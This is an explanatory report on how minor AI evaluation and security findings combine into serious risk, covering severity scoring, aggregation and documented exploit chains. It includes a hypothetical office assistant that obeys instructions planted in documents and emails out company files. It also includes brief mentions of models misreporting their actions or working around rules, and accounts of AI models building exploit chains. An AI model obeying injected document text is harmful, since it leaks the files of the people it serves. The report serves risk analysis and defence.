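# How Combining Many Minor AI Safety Findings Can Hide Serious Risk

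## From evaluation findings to a deployment decision

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. Companies that develop large AI models run many evaluations before a release, and outside testers often run more. Many of the findings are minor, such as a model answering a borderline question a little too freely, skipping a confirmation step, or misreporting what it has just done. Someone must then combine these results into one decision about whether to release the model, to whom, and under what limits. But weaknesses that look minor individually can interact to create a serious risk, and a summary that rates each weakness separately can hide it.

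### What an evaluation produces

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers of general-purpose AI models comply with EU law, gives examples of evaluation methods. They include question-and-answer sets, simulations, red-teaming (in which testers deliberately attack a model) and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model adds to what people could do without it.

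*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes four components of a test for AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with software tools. The harness is the software that lets the model act. The transcript is the full record of its steps. The outcome is the final state of the test environment, such as whether a file really changed, regardless of what the model reports. Graders, which may be programs, other models or people, score the result. A test run therefore produces a lot of evidence, but the signals that reach decision-makers are much less detailed: a pass or a fail, a failure rate, a measure of how sensitive the result is to changes, and a breakdown by stage.

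A *finding* is one recorded weakness or unwanted behaviour. It can come from an evaluation, a red-team exercise, an audit or an incident after release. A good record of a finding covers what happened, how often, and its *precondition*, which is what had to be true for it to happen. For example, a weakness that only a system administrator can trigger has administrator access as its precondition.

### Severity, likelihood and risk

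*Severity* is how bad a harm would be if it occurred, and *likelihood* is how probable it is. The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the two (European Commission, *Article 3*). So does the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal information systems. The guide also treats "predisposing condition" as a separate risk factor, alongside threat, vulnerability, impact and likelihood, but it doesn't specify how an assessor should combine the values.

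A *severity rating* is a score or label for how bad one finding is, and reviewers usually assign it to each finding in isolation. A *safeguard* is anything that makes a harm less likely or less severe, such as a filter on the model's outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, or a rule limiting access to vetted customers. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. *Overall risk* is a judgment of the system's total risk, made after considering all the separate risks, and *aggregation* is any rule or judgment used to get from the separate risks to the overall risk. According to NIST's glossary entry for *risk aggregation*, its purpose is a more complete understanding of the overall risk.

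The residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system need separate judgments. The AI Act's rule for high-risk systems, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires both to be acceptable, so a developer who has shown that the risk from each hazard is acceptable must still judge the overall risk. The interactions that Article 9 requires providers to consider are between the Act's own requirements, not between weaknesses in a system.

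"Systemic risk" has two meanings. Below, it means risk that comes from how the parts of a system combine, unless the words "in the EU sense" follow it. In EU law, it means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, rights or society. The two meanings can overlap. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the part of the Code that deals with the most capable models, lists "compounding or cascading", which means that one risk can set off others, as a characteristic that contributes to systemic risk in the EU sense. This characteristic isn't required, so a single model capability that could cause a major accident by itself would also count.

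### The path to a decision

El Filali and Bedar separate evaluation from risk assessment. In risk assessment, assessors ask what could go wrong, how bad it would be and what the organisation will not accept. In evaluation, testers run tests to find out whether those failures occur, how often and under which conditions. A finding bears on a release decision only once someone connects it to a harm the organisation cares about.

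In rough outline, a tester records the finding, a reviewer rates it, and other staff put the rating into a summary with the rest. In a NIST scheme for cybersecurity, for instance, staff document the likelihood and impact of threat events in risk registers. The registers feed an enterprise-wide risk profile, which managers use to set priorities. Decision-makers then compare the summary with *acceptance criteria*, the rules the organisation set in advance for how much risk it will tolerate.

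Developers who sign the *Code of Practice* commit to criteria of this kind. For each systemic risk in the EU sense, they normally define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They then judge whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for factors such as later model improvements, tests that failed to draw out the model's full abilities, and safeguards that are bypassed. The Code's examples do not include interactions between findings, although its wording leaves room for them.

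If the risks are acceptable, the developer may deploy the model. If not, the developer withholds, restricts (for example, through licence terms) or recalls the model, then adds safeguards and reassesses the risks. At Amazon, senior leaders review a report on the safeguards as part of a "go/no-go decision", according to a policy passage in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

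Each handover shortens the record. A long transcript becomes a paragraph, the paragraph becomes a rating of "low", and the rating is added to a count of low-rated findings. Some shortening is unavoidable, since nobody can base a decision on reading ten thousand transcripts. But the rules are weakest at the step where many risks are combined into one overall risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that developers' safety frameworks tend to set acceptance rules for individual risks, while criteria for the aggregate are often absent or implicit.

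### Three weaknesses that are harmless apart

In a hypothetical example, a company tests an AI office assistant that reads documents and can send files by email. The testers record three findings.

| Finding | Why it looks harmless alone | What supplies the missing condition |
|---|---|---|
| A. The assistant sometimes obeys instructions that it comes across inside a document | Only trusted staff write the documents | B, which lets outsiders add documents |
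| B. Outsiders can add documents to a shared folder | A document does nothing until someone acts on it | A, which makes the assistant act on it |
| C. The assistant sends files without asking for confirmation | Only its owner gives it instructions | A, which lets a document give instructions too |

Each of the three weaknesses depends on a condition that another one provides. Together they let an outsider obtain the company's files, but this route is closed if any one of them is missing.

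All three reviewers may have done their work correctly. The reviewer of C, for example, judged a hostile instruction to be very unlikely, which was correct on the assumption that only the owner gives instructions. A and B make that assumption false. Harm through C is now about as likely as an outsider attempting it, which may be close to certain for a widely used product. A is also more severe, because its worst result is now a leak rather than an odd summary of a document. The error occurs when someone summarizing the results reads "three low-rated findings" as "low risk" and nobody rechecks the assumptions behind the ratings.

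The ratings are also a poor guide to repairs. Fixing any one of the three findings blocks the route, so a team that knew the preconditions could choose the easiest fix, perhaps closing the folder to outsiders. With only the ratings, the team will put all three findings at the bottom of its queue.

### Chaining, accumulation and shared cause

The office assistant is a case of *chaining*. In an exploit chain, an attacker uses several weaknesses in sequence, each making the next one usable. The NIST guide has a similar concept, the threat scenario, which is a set of separate events, ordered in time, that lead to harm. Whether weaknesses form a chain depends on how they fit together and hardly at all on how many there are, so two can be enough.

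*Accumulation* occurs when one small failure recurs across many uses, and it needs no connection between weaknesses. If a failure has probability *p* in each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A failure with a 1 in 10,000 chance per use has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in 10,000 uses, and a product with ten million uses a day would have about a thousand such failures daily. El Filali and Bedar give the example of an agent that succeeds at rebooking a flight 70% of the time. It has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 0.7³, or 34.3%, chance of succeeding all three times. The same test result can therefore look reassuring or alarming depending on which figure the summary includes.

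Harm to one person can also build up over time. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. Over several months and many separate chats, ChatGPT had given him harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times. Some of those replies were harmful on their own, so the case is not purely one of minor outputs adding up. But it shows why a test that scores a single reply or short conversation can miss the harm. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers evaluate many controls on model behaviour only over short interactions.

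With a *shared cause*, also called a common cause, one condition makes several safeguards fail together. For example, a filter on requests, a filter on answers and a monitoring program might all rely on the same language model, which processes one language poorly. Testers record a separate finding for each safeguard and rate each as minor because there are two other safeguards. If each safeguard missed one harmful message in a hundred, and the misses were independent, all three would miss one in a million. If the misses all come from the one language problem, the rate at which all three fail could be close to one in a hundred. This differs from a chain because no safeguard's failure helps cause another. Repairing an unrelated fault in one filter would not remove the problem.

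Each case calls for different evidence. To establish a chain, testers must show that one weakness supplies what the next one requires. For accumulation, they need the failure rate and the expected number of uses. For a shared cause, they need to know which components the safeguards share. The cases can overlap. For example, an attacker who can try an unreliable chain thousands of times needs it to work only once.

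### The opposite error

Reviewers can also see a pattern where there is none and block a safe release because of it. Fifty findings form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. No team can test them all, but a worried reviewer can easily think up a story that connects some of them. In the office example, the assistant might not read the folder that outsiders can reach. The three findings would then sound just as alarming together, even though the route would not exist.

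Faults in the tests also produce false patterns, and a single faulty script may account for forty recorded failures. El Filali and Bedar describe how leftover files or cached data from one test run can affect later runs, so that many failures appear together and look like a decline in the model when their shared cause is in the test setup. They also advise that when a system fails every one of many trials, testers should suspect a broken task or grader before concluding that the system is incapable.

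Reviewers can sometimes disagree about what a single failure means. El Filali and Bedar mention a flight-booking test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy. The model failed the test as written but solved the user's problem. One reviewer could reasonably file this as a grading fault, and another as a small sign that the model works around rules. Which of them is right may depend on other findings, so reviewers still need to look for patterns, even at the risk of seeing false ones. When they do see a false pattern, users go without a useful system and engineers spend time on a fault that the model does not have.

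### What a rating leaves out

A decision-maker who receives the ratings without the preconditions cannot tell whether a supposed chain of findings is real, which repair would do the most good, or when a rating is out of date. According to the Future of Life Institute copy of the Code, signatories must update their report on a model if its access to tools changes in a way that materially undermines their case for its safety. Staff can look up which findings a new tool affects if the files list preconditions; otherwise, they have to reassess everything or guess.

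Some of this information exists before a release. Under the *Code of Practice*, developers model the pathways by which a systemic risk in the EU sense could materialise, and they state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for acceptability would fail. But they may express the resulting estimate as a single word such as "moderate". After a serious incident, they have to report the chain of events that led to it and analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed, but that chain will have been described beforehand only if someone thought to model it.

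A weakness may also be rated "low" either because it would do little harm even if everything around it failed, or only because a particular safeguard or limit prevents the harm, as with the assistant that sends files without asking. In the second case, the rating depends partly on the safeguard, but an engineer who later removes the safeguard can't tell that from the word "low".

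## How severity scores rate one finding at a time

Software security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate one flaw at a time on a scale from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US nonprofit that supports computer security incident response teams, maintains CVSS and released the current version, 4.0, in November 2023. AI safety findings differ from software flaws in many ways, but the CVSS rules and scoring software are public, so anyone can check what happens to a finding's preconditions when an analyst scores it.

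### From metrics to a number

An analyst begins with the eleven base metrics in FIRST's specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023). Five describe how an attacker could exploit the flaw: where the attacker has to be, whether they must get past built-in defences, whether the attack depends on particular conditions in the target, what access they need beforehand, and whether another person has to do something, such as open a file. The other six describe the damage. The analyst rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity (whether data and systems can still be trusted) and availability as none, low or high, first for the flawed system and then for any other affected system.

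The organisation that runs the software can adjust the score with threat metrics and environmental metrics. Threat metrics cover how far attackers have got in exploiting the flaw, and environmental metrics cover the organisation's own safeguards and the importance of the system. If the organisation leaves these metrics out, the calculation uses worst-case values for them.

The scale comes from expert judgment. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), the working group sorted about 15 million possible combinations of metrics into 270 sets, asked experts to compare the sets, and ranked them with the Elo method, which is also used to rank chess players. A score is therefore closer to a place in a ranking than to an amount of harm, so a flaw that scores 8 is not twice as bad as one that scores 4.

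The scale has four bands above zero: Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 to 10.0). Five members of a working group of more than 30 marked where they thought the boundaries should fall, and the group averaged their answers.

### One score worked through

The user guide includes an operating system flaw that reveals the administrator's password to anyone with an ordinary account on the machine.

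| Metric | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Local | The attacker must already be on the machine |
| Attack complexity | Low | A trivial request is enough |
| Attack requirements | None | The attack needs no special conditions |
| Privileges required | Low | The attacker needs an ordinary account |
| User interaction | None | Nobody else has to act |
| Impact on this system | High for all three losses | The attacker can log back in as administrator |
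| Impact on other systems | None | The analyst counts no damage elsewhere |

The published score of 8.5, which is High, comes from a lookup table and a small correction. The most severe flaws in this flaw's set score 8.7, and the next set down for ease of access scores 7.0, a gap of 1.7. This flaw is two steps down in a set with four levels, so its deduction is half that gap, 0.85. The calculation averages this deduction with three others, which are all zero because the flaw is at the top of its set for complexity, impact and exploit activity. The average is about 0.21, and 8.7 − 0.21 rounds to 8.5.

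### Where preconditions enter

Other published scores show how much each precondition affects the score. The security practitioner anpa1200, in *v3.1 vs v4.0*, scores a flaw that has the same high impacts and that anyone can exploit over a network without an account. *Understanding the latest CVSS 4.0* (2023), a set of slides from the security consultancy Cyphere, covers a flaw in the NGINX web server that matches the password example in every metric except attack requirements.

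| What the attacker needs | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| A network connection | 9.3 | Critical |
| Local access and an ordinary account | 8.5 | High |
| Local access, an ordinary account and particular conditions in the target | 7.3 | High |

The deductions are reasonable for a single flaw, since far more people can reach a server over the internet than hold an account on it. But under the specification, the metric doesn't cover how an attacker gets the account, so the first flaw still scores 8.5 even if a second flaw gives attackers accounts.

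Impact has a similar limit. FIRST tells analysts to count only outcomes they are confident an attacker can achieve. If a web server discloses its administrator's password to strangers, the analyst counts only the disclosure, because the attacker may have nowhere to use the password. But another finding in the same batch might be an exposed login page where the attacker could use it.

All three scores in these examples are at least High, so the need for prior access does not make a serious flaw look minor here. Flaws get low scores mainly because their direct effects are small. A flaw with a small effect can still matter a great deal if that effect is the access another flaw requires.

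The vector string, a short code that lists the value of every metric, keeps some of this information. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to publish the vector with it, so a reader can see that an attacker needs low privileges to exploit a flaw. But the vector doesn't identify the account or the other flaws that could provide it. A list sorted by score or band also omits the vector.

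### Scoring a chain

FIRST designed CVSS to rate individual vulnerabilities, but its user guide also explains how to score a chain. The analyst combines the least restrictive access conditions among the flaws in the chain with the worst impacts among them.

In the guide's example, flaw A has the same metrics as the password flaw above. Flaw B lets a remote attacker without an account run code on the machine if a user interacts with the attack, but its impact is low. Exploiting B gives the attacker the local access that A requires, so the chain has B's access conditions and A's impact.

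The guide lists the three vectors without scores. FIRST's calculator gives 8.5 for A, 5.3 for B and 8.7 for the chain. The chain scores only slightly higher than A because A was already High, but the practical change is large because an attacker no longer needs an account on the machine to take full control of it. Someone who sees only B's score would know it is a Medium finding but not that it can be used to reach A.

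The method can also understate a chain. Suppose one flaw leaks half of a secret key and another leaks the other half. An analyst might reasonably rate the confidentiality impact of each as low. The worst impact on the list is then low, even though an attacker who exploits both flaws gets the whole key. The analyst would have to assess the combined outcome itself to get the right answer.

CVSS does not require analysts to look for chains, so an analyst who rates a hundred flaws separately and never considers a combination has still used it as FIRST designed it. FIRST describes chaining as guidance and "not a formal metric", and calls it "acceptable" to combine scores. An analyst who scores a chain is responsible for identifying its members and should list their separate scores beside the combined one. The analyst may also name types of flaw that often combine with the one under review, which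 warns users without giving attackers instructions.

### The case for leaving risk to the user

FIRST defends the base score as a measure of severity that nobody should use alone to assess risk. A software vendor has good reason to leave context out of the score, because it doesn't know what else a customer runs or which other flaws the customer has left unpatched. The same flaw may be useless to an attacker at one company but let them complete an attack at another.

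A customer's analyst can add this context, because the specification lets them override a base metric, including in ways that raise the score. For example, if the customer's setup grants administrative privileges without a login, the analyst can change "high privileges required" to "none". An analyst who knows that another flaw gives an attacker those privileges could make the same change.

This division of work depends on customers doing their part. FIRST notes that organisations that supply scores, including the US National Vulnerability Database, typically provide only base scores. According to anpa1200, almost every security team sorts its list by score and starts at the top. That is one practitioner's impression, but sorting is the easiest thing to do with a list of scores.

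The defence is weaker for an AI developer that tests its own model. Its staff both rate the findings and decide on the release, so they already hold much of the context that a software vendor lacks. Outsiders often see only a summary, so they may be unable to consider the findings together if nobody inside the company does.

### Decision trees and exploit predictions

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University developed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which recommends an action instead of producing a number. In the version that the US cybersecurity agency CISA uses, an analyst works through a decision tree based on whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control it would give them, and how badly it would affect the organisation's mission and the public. This leads to one of four outcomes,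 from "Track" (no special action for now) to "Act" (fixing the flaw as soon as possible with senior managers involved).

SSVC considers context earlier than a CVSS base score does, but each pass through its decision tree still concerns one flaw. An analyst who knows about a second flaw can change an answer because of it, for instance by judging that an attacker could now automate the attack. The tree has no branch for combinations, so the analyst can only account for a chain they already know about.

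The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, is a statistical model that estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a particular flaw within the next 30 days. It can reflect chains indirectly, because a modest flaw's probability may rise if attackers regularly exploit it as the first step. But the estimate doesn't identify the other flaw in the chain, and a new combination has no history of exploitation for the model to use.

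Multiplying two EPSS estimates can understate the chance that both flaws will be exploited. Suppose two flaws each have a 2% chance of exploitation. Multiplying gives a 0.04% chance for both, which is correct if the events are independent. But if attackers only use the two flaws as a pair, the chance is 2%, fifty times as high.

### When findings outnumber the people who can fix them

A team with ten findings could ignore the scores and read everything, but software security teams now have far more. The public catalogue of known software flaws gives each one a CVE record. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new records for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted slightly fewer, and its total for all of 2025 was 48,150. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI. Greig (2026), in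 *Google*, reports that Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August.

VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of the recorded flaws, so fixing everything in order of severity would waste much of the effort. In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) argues that teams should also consider exploitation data, how exposed each system is, and the effect on the business. These factors usefully correct a severity score, but a team can apply all of them and still consider each flaw separately.

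Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows the same pressure at the stage where people check and repair flaws. The project uses Claude models to find flaws in other organisations' software, so its findings are not failures of Claude. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger as of 2 November 2026. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 findings, of which the ledger listed 7,349. Of these, 217 were marked as fixed, 4,866 had gone to the software's maintainers but were not marked as fixed, and 193 were still waiting to be reported. The rest were 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings.

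The number of fixes depends on the definition. Anthropic (2026) reports that 629 of the 5,087 flaws it has disclosed are patched, about one in eight. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, attributes the difference in counts to the ledger, where only 217 of the 629 have the status "fixed". By either count, fixes lag far behind findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that the total grew by 11,813 findings between 8 September and 2 November, while the number marked as fixed grew by 15. Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck itself sells vulnerability data.

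Checking is slow too. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings, about 17%. Anthropic calls this human review the step that limits the rate of disclosure, and it prioritizes findings rated high or critical. The rating can also determine how people handle a report. According to Cornelißen, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, have accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues since 26 October because of the volume of reports. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for high and critical flaws from January 2027.

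A low rating can therefore mean that nobody examines a finding closely. This is a sensible way to ration attention if the ratings are right and the findings are unrelated. But if a low-rated flaw provides the access needed to exploit another, the person who could have noticed the connection may never open the report.

Rating everything high does not help either. VulnCheck cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers put 51.3% in those bands. When nine in ten findings are marked urgent, maintainers can barely use the rating to decide what to fix first. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had assessed 34 of them by early November. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity. Every such report takes time a maintainer could have spent on a real flaw, or on checking how two real flaws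 interact.

### Ratings for AI safety findings

CVSS works for some failures of AI systems. If an AI agent sends private files to a stranger or deletes a database, the analyst can record a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. But CVSS is designed for cases with an attacker, and an agent may delete the database without one. The score also leaves out how often the failure occurs in normal use, which matters for a product with millions of daily users.

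Refusal failures are harder to score because analysts can agree about what a chatbot did but disagree about whether it counts as an impact. If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions that it should have refused to give, but leaks no private data, changes no files and stays online, one analyst could record no impact and give a score of 0.0. Another could argue that the chatbot's safety training is a form of protection, and that the failure is therefore a high integrity impact, because the specification counts "a complete loss of protection" as one. That reading gives a score of 8.7 if anyone can trigger the failure over the internet without an account.

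Microsoft publishes a more specialised severity classification for security vulnerabilities in its AI systems. OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, has developed an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which starts from CVSS and adds factors for agents, such as autonomy and access to tools. Both mainly cover security, so neither settles how to rate a chatbot that is too willing to answer or an agent that skips a confirmation step.

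Developers' public reports on their models generally don't cite a common severity scale for such behaviour the way security advisories cite CVSS. They usually give rates, such as the percentage of harmful requests that a model refused or of test tasks in which an agent took a prohibited action. A rate measures how often a failure occurred in one set of tests, but gives little indication of how bad it was. The failures behind a 2% rate might be rude jokes or usable instructions for a weapon. The rate also depends on the prompts, so a 2% rate from one developer may not be comparable to a 2% rate from another.

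When a report calls a behaviour "minor" or "low risk", readers often have nothing like a vector string to check the rating against, so they cannot tell whether it depends on a safeguard or limit that the developer might later remove.

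## Documented exploit chains and the ratings of their parts

In popular accounts of cyberattacks, attackers often combine a few low-severity flaws to take over a whole system. The strong form of this claim is that every flaw in the chain was minor, and the weaker form is that a minor flaw made an already serious one worse. A team with a long list of findings needs to know which is more common. If most chains include a serious flaw, the team can break most of them by fixing everything rated High or Critical, and the rest can wait. If attackers often succeed with minor flaws alone, the team can't put off fixing those. Most of the cases below have official ratings that anyone can check. In this section, a minor flaw is one with a CVSS rating of Low or Medium.

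### Four flaws in an Ivanti appliance

In September 2024, attackers broke into the Cloud Service Appliance, a network device made by the software company Ivanti. They used four flaws in two main chains, according to *Threat Actors Chained Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Cloud Service Applications*, a January 2025 joint advisory from CISA and the FBI. *Multiple Ivanti Cloud Service Application Vulnerabilities* (2025), an advisory from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, lists the flaws' ratings.

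| Flaw | What the attacker needs first | What the attacker gains | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-8963 | A network connection | Access to restricted functions | 9.4, Critical |
| CVE-2024-8190 | Administrator access | The ability to run code on the appliance | 7.2, High |
| CVE-2024-9380 | Administrator access | The ability to run code on the appliance | 7.2, High |
| CVE-2024-9379 | Administrator access | The ability to run database commands | 7.2, High |

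Both chains began with the Critical flaw. In one, the attackers combined it with CVE-2024-8190 to steal administrator credentials, then logged in and used CVE-2024-9380 to install hidden programs that would let them return. At one victim, the attackers then reached two other servers. In the other chain, the attackers combined the Critical flaw with CVE-2024-9379, but CISA and the FBI saw no sign that they installed a working program.

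Other sources give slightly different scores. GCVE (2024), a public vulnerability database, lists a US National Vulnerability Database score of 9.1 for the Critical flaw, and TechTarget reports a Medium score of 6.5 for CVE-2024-9379. Whichever score is used, an attacker needed a Critical flaw to get in, so the Ivanti case does not support the strong claim.

One organisation discovered the attack when an administrator saw unfamiliar user accounts appear, and another when security software raised an alert as the attackers ran their code. A third used technical clues from the first two to recognise the attack quickly. All three replaced the affected machines before the attackers could get further.

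Two of the High flaws, CVE-2024-9379 and CVE-2024-9380, were also present in version 5.0 of the appliance, which did not have the Critical one. According to Ivanti, nobody had exploited them there. Ivanti (2024) reported attacks on a limited number of customers who ran the older version, where the flaws could be chained. The versions may have differed in other ways, such as how many customers used them, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But the difference is what one would expect if a flaw that only an administrator can use is of little use to an attacker who can't otherwise get in.

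### The Palo Alto pair

In November 2024, attackers chained two flaws in Palo Alto Networks firewalls. The first let anyone who could reach the firewall's management page become an administrator, and the company's advisory, *CVE-2024-0012 PAN-OS*, scores it 9.3 (Critical). The second let an administrator act with root privileges, the highest level of control over the device, and the company's advisory, *CVE-2024-9474 PAN-OS*, scores it 6.9 (Medium).

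Palo Alto Networks' researchers discovered the first flaw by investigating signs of an attack. Tech Monitor reports that the company first warned customers on 8 November. The security firm Rapid7 (2024) records that both flaws had identifiers by 18 November, so for up to ten days customers knew about a possible attack without knowing which flaws it used or how severe they were. Unit 42, the company's threat research team, saw attackers run commands and install malicious software on the firewalls. The attacks increased after outside researchers published technical details on 19 November.

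*CVSS scored these two Palo Alto CVEs as manageable* (Columbus, 2026), a headline from April 2026, shows how such cases get simplified. One of the two flaws scored 9.3, near the top of the scale, and Palo Alto Networks gave it its highest urgency rating. Columbus writes that the pair gave attackers root access to 13,000 devices, but that number is uncertain. Tech Monitor cites a count of just over 2,000 compromised firewalls from Shadowserver, an organisation that monitors internet threats. That count dates from the first days of the attacks, so the final total may have been higher.

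The Medium rating depends on the version of CVSS. The score of 6.9 is a tenth of a point below High, and INCIBE's *CVE-2024-9474* (2024), an entry in a Spanish government database, also lists a High score of 7.2 under the older version.

The CVSS score can't show what the second flaw added. Under FIRST's method for scoring a chain, the Critical flaw already has both the easiest access and the worst impacts, so the chain gets the same 9.3 as that flaw alone, even though the attacker now has root control of the device as well as administrator access. Palo Alto Networks dealt with this by giving the Medium flaw, like the Critical one, its highest urgency rating. That rating doesn't change the score, so a team that sorted its list by score would not benefit from it.

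The security company Armis reports that in February 2025 attackers combined the Medium flaw with the newly discovered CVE-2025-0108 and one other flaw, again to gain root control. They started within days of the patch for CVE-2025-0108. By then, the Medium flaw and its rating had been public for almost three months. The advisories show that version 10.1 of the firewall software had the Medium flaw but never had the Critical one from November. An owner of such a firewall could reasonably have put off the update, since only an administrator could use the Medium flaw. But an attacker who found another way to get administrator access could then use the unpatched flaw to gain root control.

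The February attacks are better evidence about ratings than the earlier Ivanti attacks and the first Palo Alto attacks. Those earlier attacks used flaws that the vendors had not yet fixed and, in most cases, had not announced, so a low rating can hardly have misled customers into ignoring them.

### Four Medium ratings at Juniper

A case from 2023 comes closer to the strong claim. On 17 August, the network equipment maker Juniper Networks announced four flaws that an outside researcher had found in the web interface of its firewalls and switches. According to iTnews' *Juniper web management interface open to RCE*, each flaw scored 5.3, a Medium rating, but the chain scored 9.8. The Hacker News (2023) quotes Juniper's warning that an attacker without an account might be able to combine the flaws to run code on a device.

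Juniper followed FIRST's recommendation and published a combined score for the chain in its advisory. But Rapid7 pointed out that most security tools would probably show customers only the 5.3 for each flaw, so customers might not install the update as urgently as they should.

A month later, on 18 September, a VulnCheck researcher showed that attackers could run code using only one of the four flaws, CVE-2023-36845. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reports this in its advisory *Multiple Junos OS Vulnerabilities* (2023), and iTnews' *Juniper Networks acknowledges new spin on firewall vulnerability* covers Juniper's response. The flaw's public record at GCVE (2023) now has a score of 9.8 from Juniper, and CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 13 November.

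Researchers demonstrated an attack that chained two of the flaws, both rated Medium at the time. One of those ratings was wrong, because that flaw was enough for an attack on its own. So the case shows that flaws rated Medium can combine into a serious attack, but not that minor flaws can. Juniper's first description of the misrated flaw mentioned a "partial loss of integrity, which may allow chaining". This fits FIRST's instruction to count only the effects that an analyst is confident an attacker can achieve. A Medium rating can therefore mean that nobody has yet found the worst use of a flaw. Customers who acted on the chain's score were also protected from the single-flaw attack, a month before anyone demonstrated it.

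### Cloudflare's test on its own code

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes as strikingly capable at computer security tasks. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing. Five of the same researchers write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) that their greatest concern in internal testing was the model's ability both to make flaws usable and to combine them into complete attacks.

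Cloudflare, an internet security and network services company, tested the model on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Its report, *Project Glasswing* (May 2026), describes the main change as the model's ability to build exploit chains. The model could combine low-severity bugs that would "traditionally sit invisible in a backlog" into a single, more severe exploit.

In Cloudflare's tests, other leading models found a fair number of the same bugs. They often explained well why a bug mattered but stopped before building a working chain, which left open whether an attacker could use the bug at all. If this is typical, combining the bugs was the harder step, and an earlier model's list of findings could look much the same but contain much less information about the risk.

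Of these cases, Cloudflare's account supports the strong claim most directly, but outsiders can't check it. The company didn't publish the number of bugs or chains, the rate of false findings, the costs, or the ratings of the bugs in each chain, so readers can't tell whether the chains consisted only of low-severity bugs. Cloudflare also sells products that it presents as a defence against such attacks. However, its engineers had the code and could confirm each bug, and they report fixing the ones that needed it.

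### Cheaper chains in 2026

In August 2026, researchers at the security company XBOW used OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol model to chain three flaws in Google's Chrome browser. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) describes the resulting attack, which could run code on a Windows computer as soon as the user loaded a web page. The work took six days and about $40,000 in AI charges. Google confirmed and fixed all three flaws and paid XBOW $250,000, its largest reward for a Chrome exploit.

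Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, the researcher who built the chain with AI agents, estimated that before language models a team of four would have needed six to nine months. But the six days followed months of preparation. XBOW had set itself the challenge in January, and its first complete chain took two months. The $40,000 covers only AI charges for the final run, not salaries or the earlier work. People also chose the targets, questioned the agents' results and decided which flaws to combine.

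One version of the chain nearly failed because Google already knew about one of its flaws, but XBOW had prepared substitutes and used one instead. Fixing one flaw in a chain blocks that route, but an attacker with a substitute can rebuild the chain, as attackers did with the Palo Alto flaw in February 2025.

In October, Anthropic described five more exploit chains, which an unreleased model had built in laboratory tests.

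| Target | What the exploit does | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Runs code on the user's computer | The user visits a web page |
| Safari | Reads data from other sites where the user is signed in | The user visits a web page |
| Android | Copies data from a locked phone | Physical access to the phone |
| Windows | Crashes a server and can keep it offline | A server with a particular network feature on |
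| Linux | Takes full control of a server | A server with a particular network feature on |

Anthropic reports that the work on these exploit chains needed "little human involvement". But The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not explain what people did at each step, so readers can't judge how much of each chain the model built alone. Anthropic also says vendors have patched all the flaws. This is easier to verify, and Apple and Google credit Anthropic for some of the patches.

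Anthropic has also tested models on published security patches, which attackers can study to find the flaws they fix. Given 21 patches for the core of Windows, Mythos Preview built eight complete exploit chains that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic concludes that a lack of expertise, long the main obstacle to this kind of work, is largely no longer an obstacle. An attacker would still have to find targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection.

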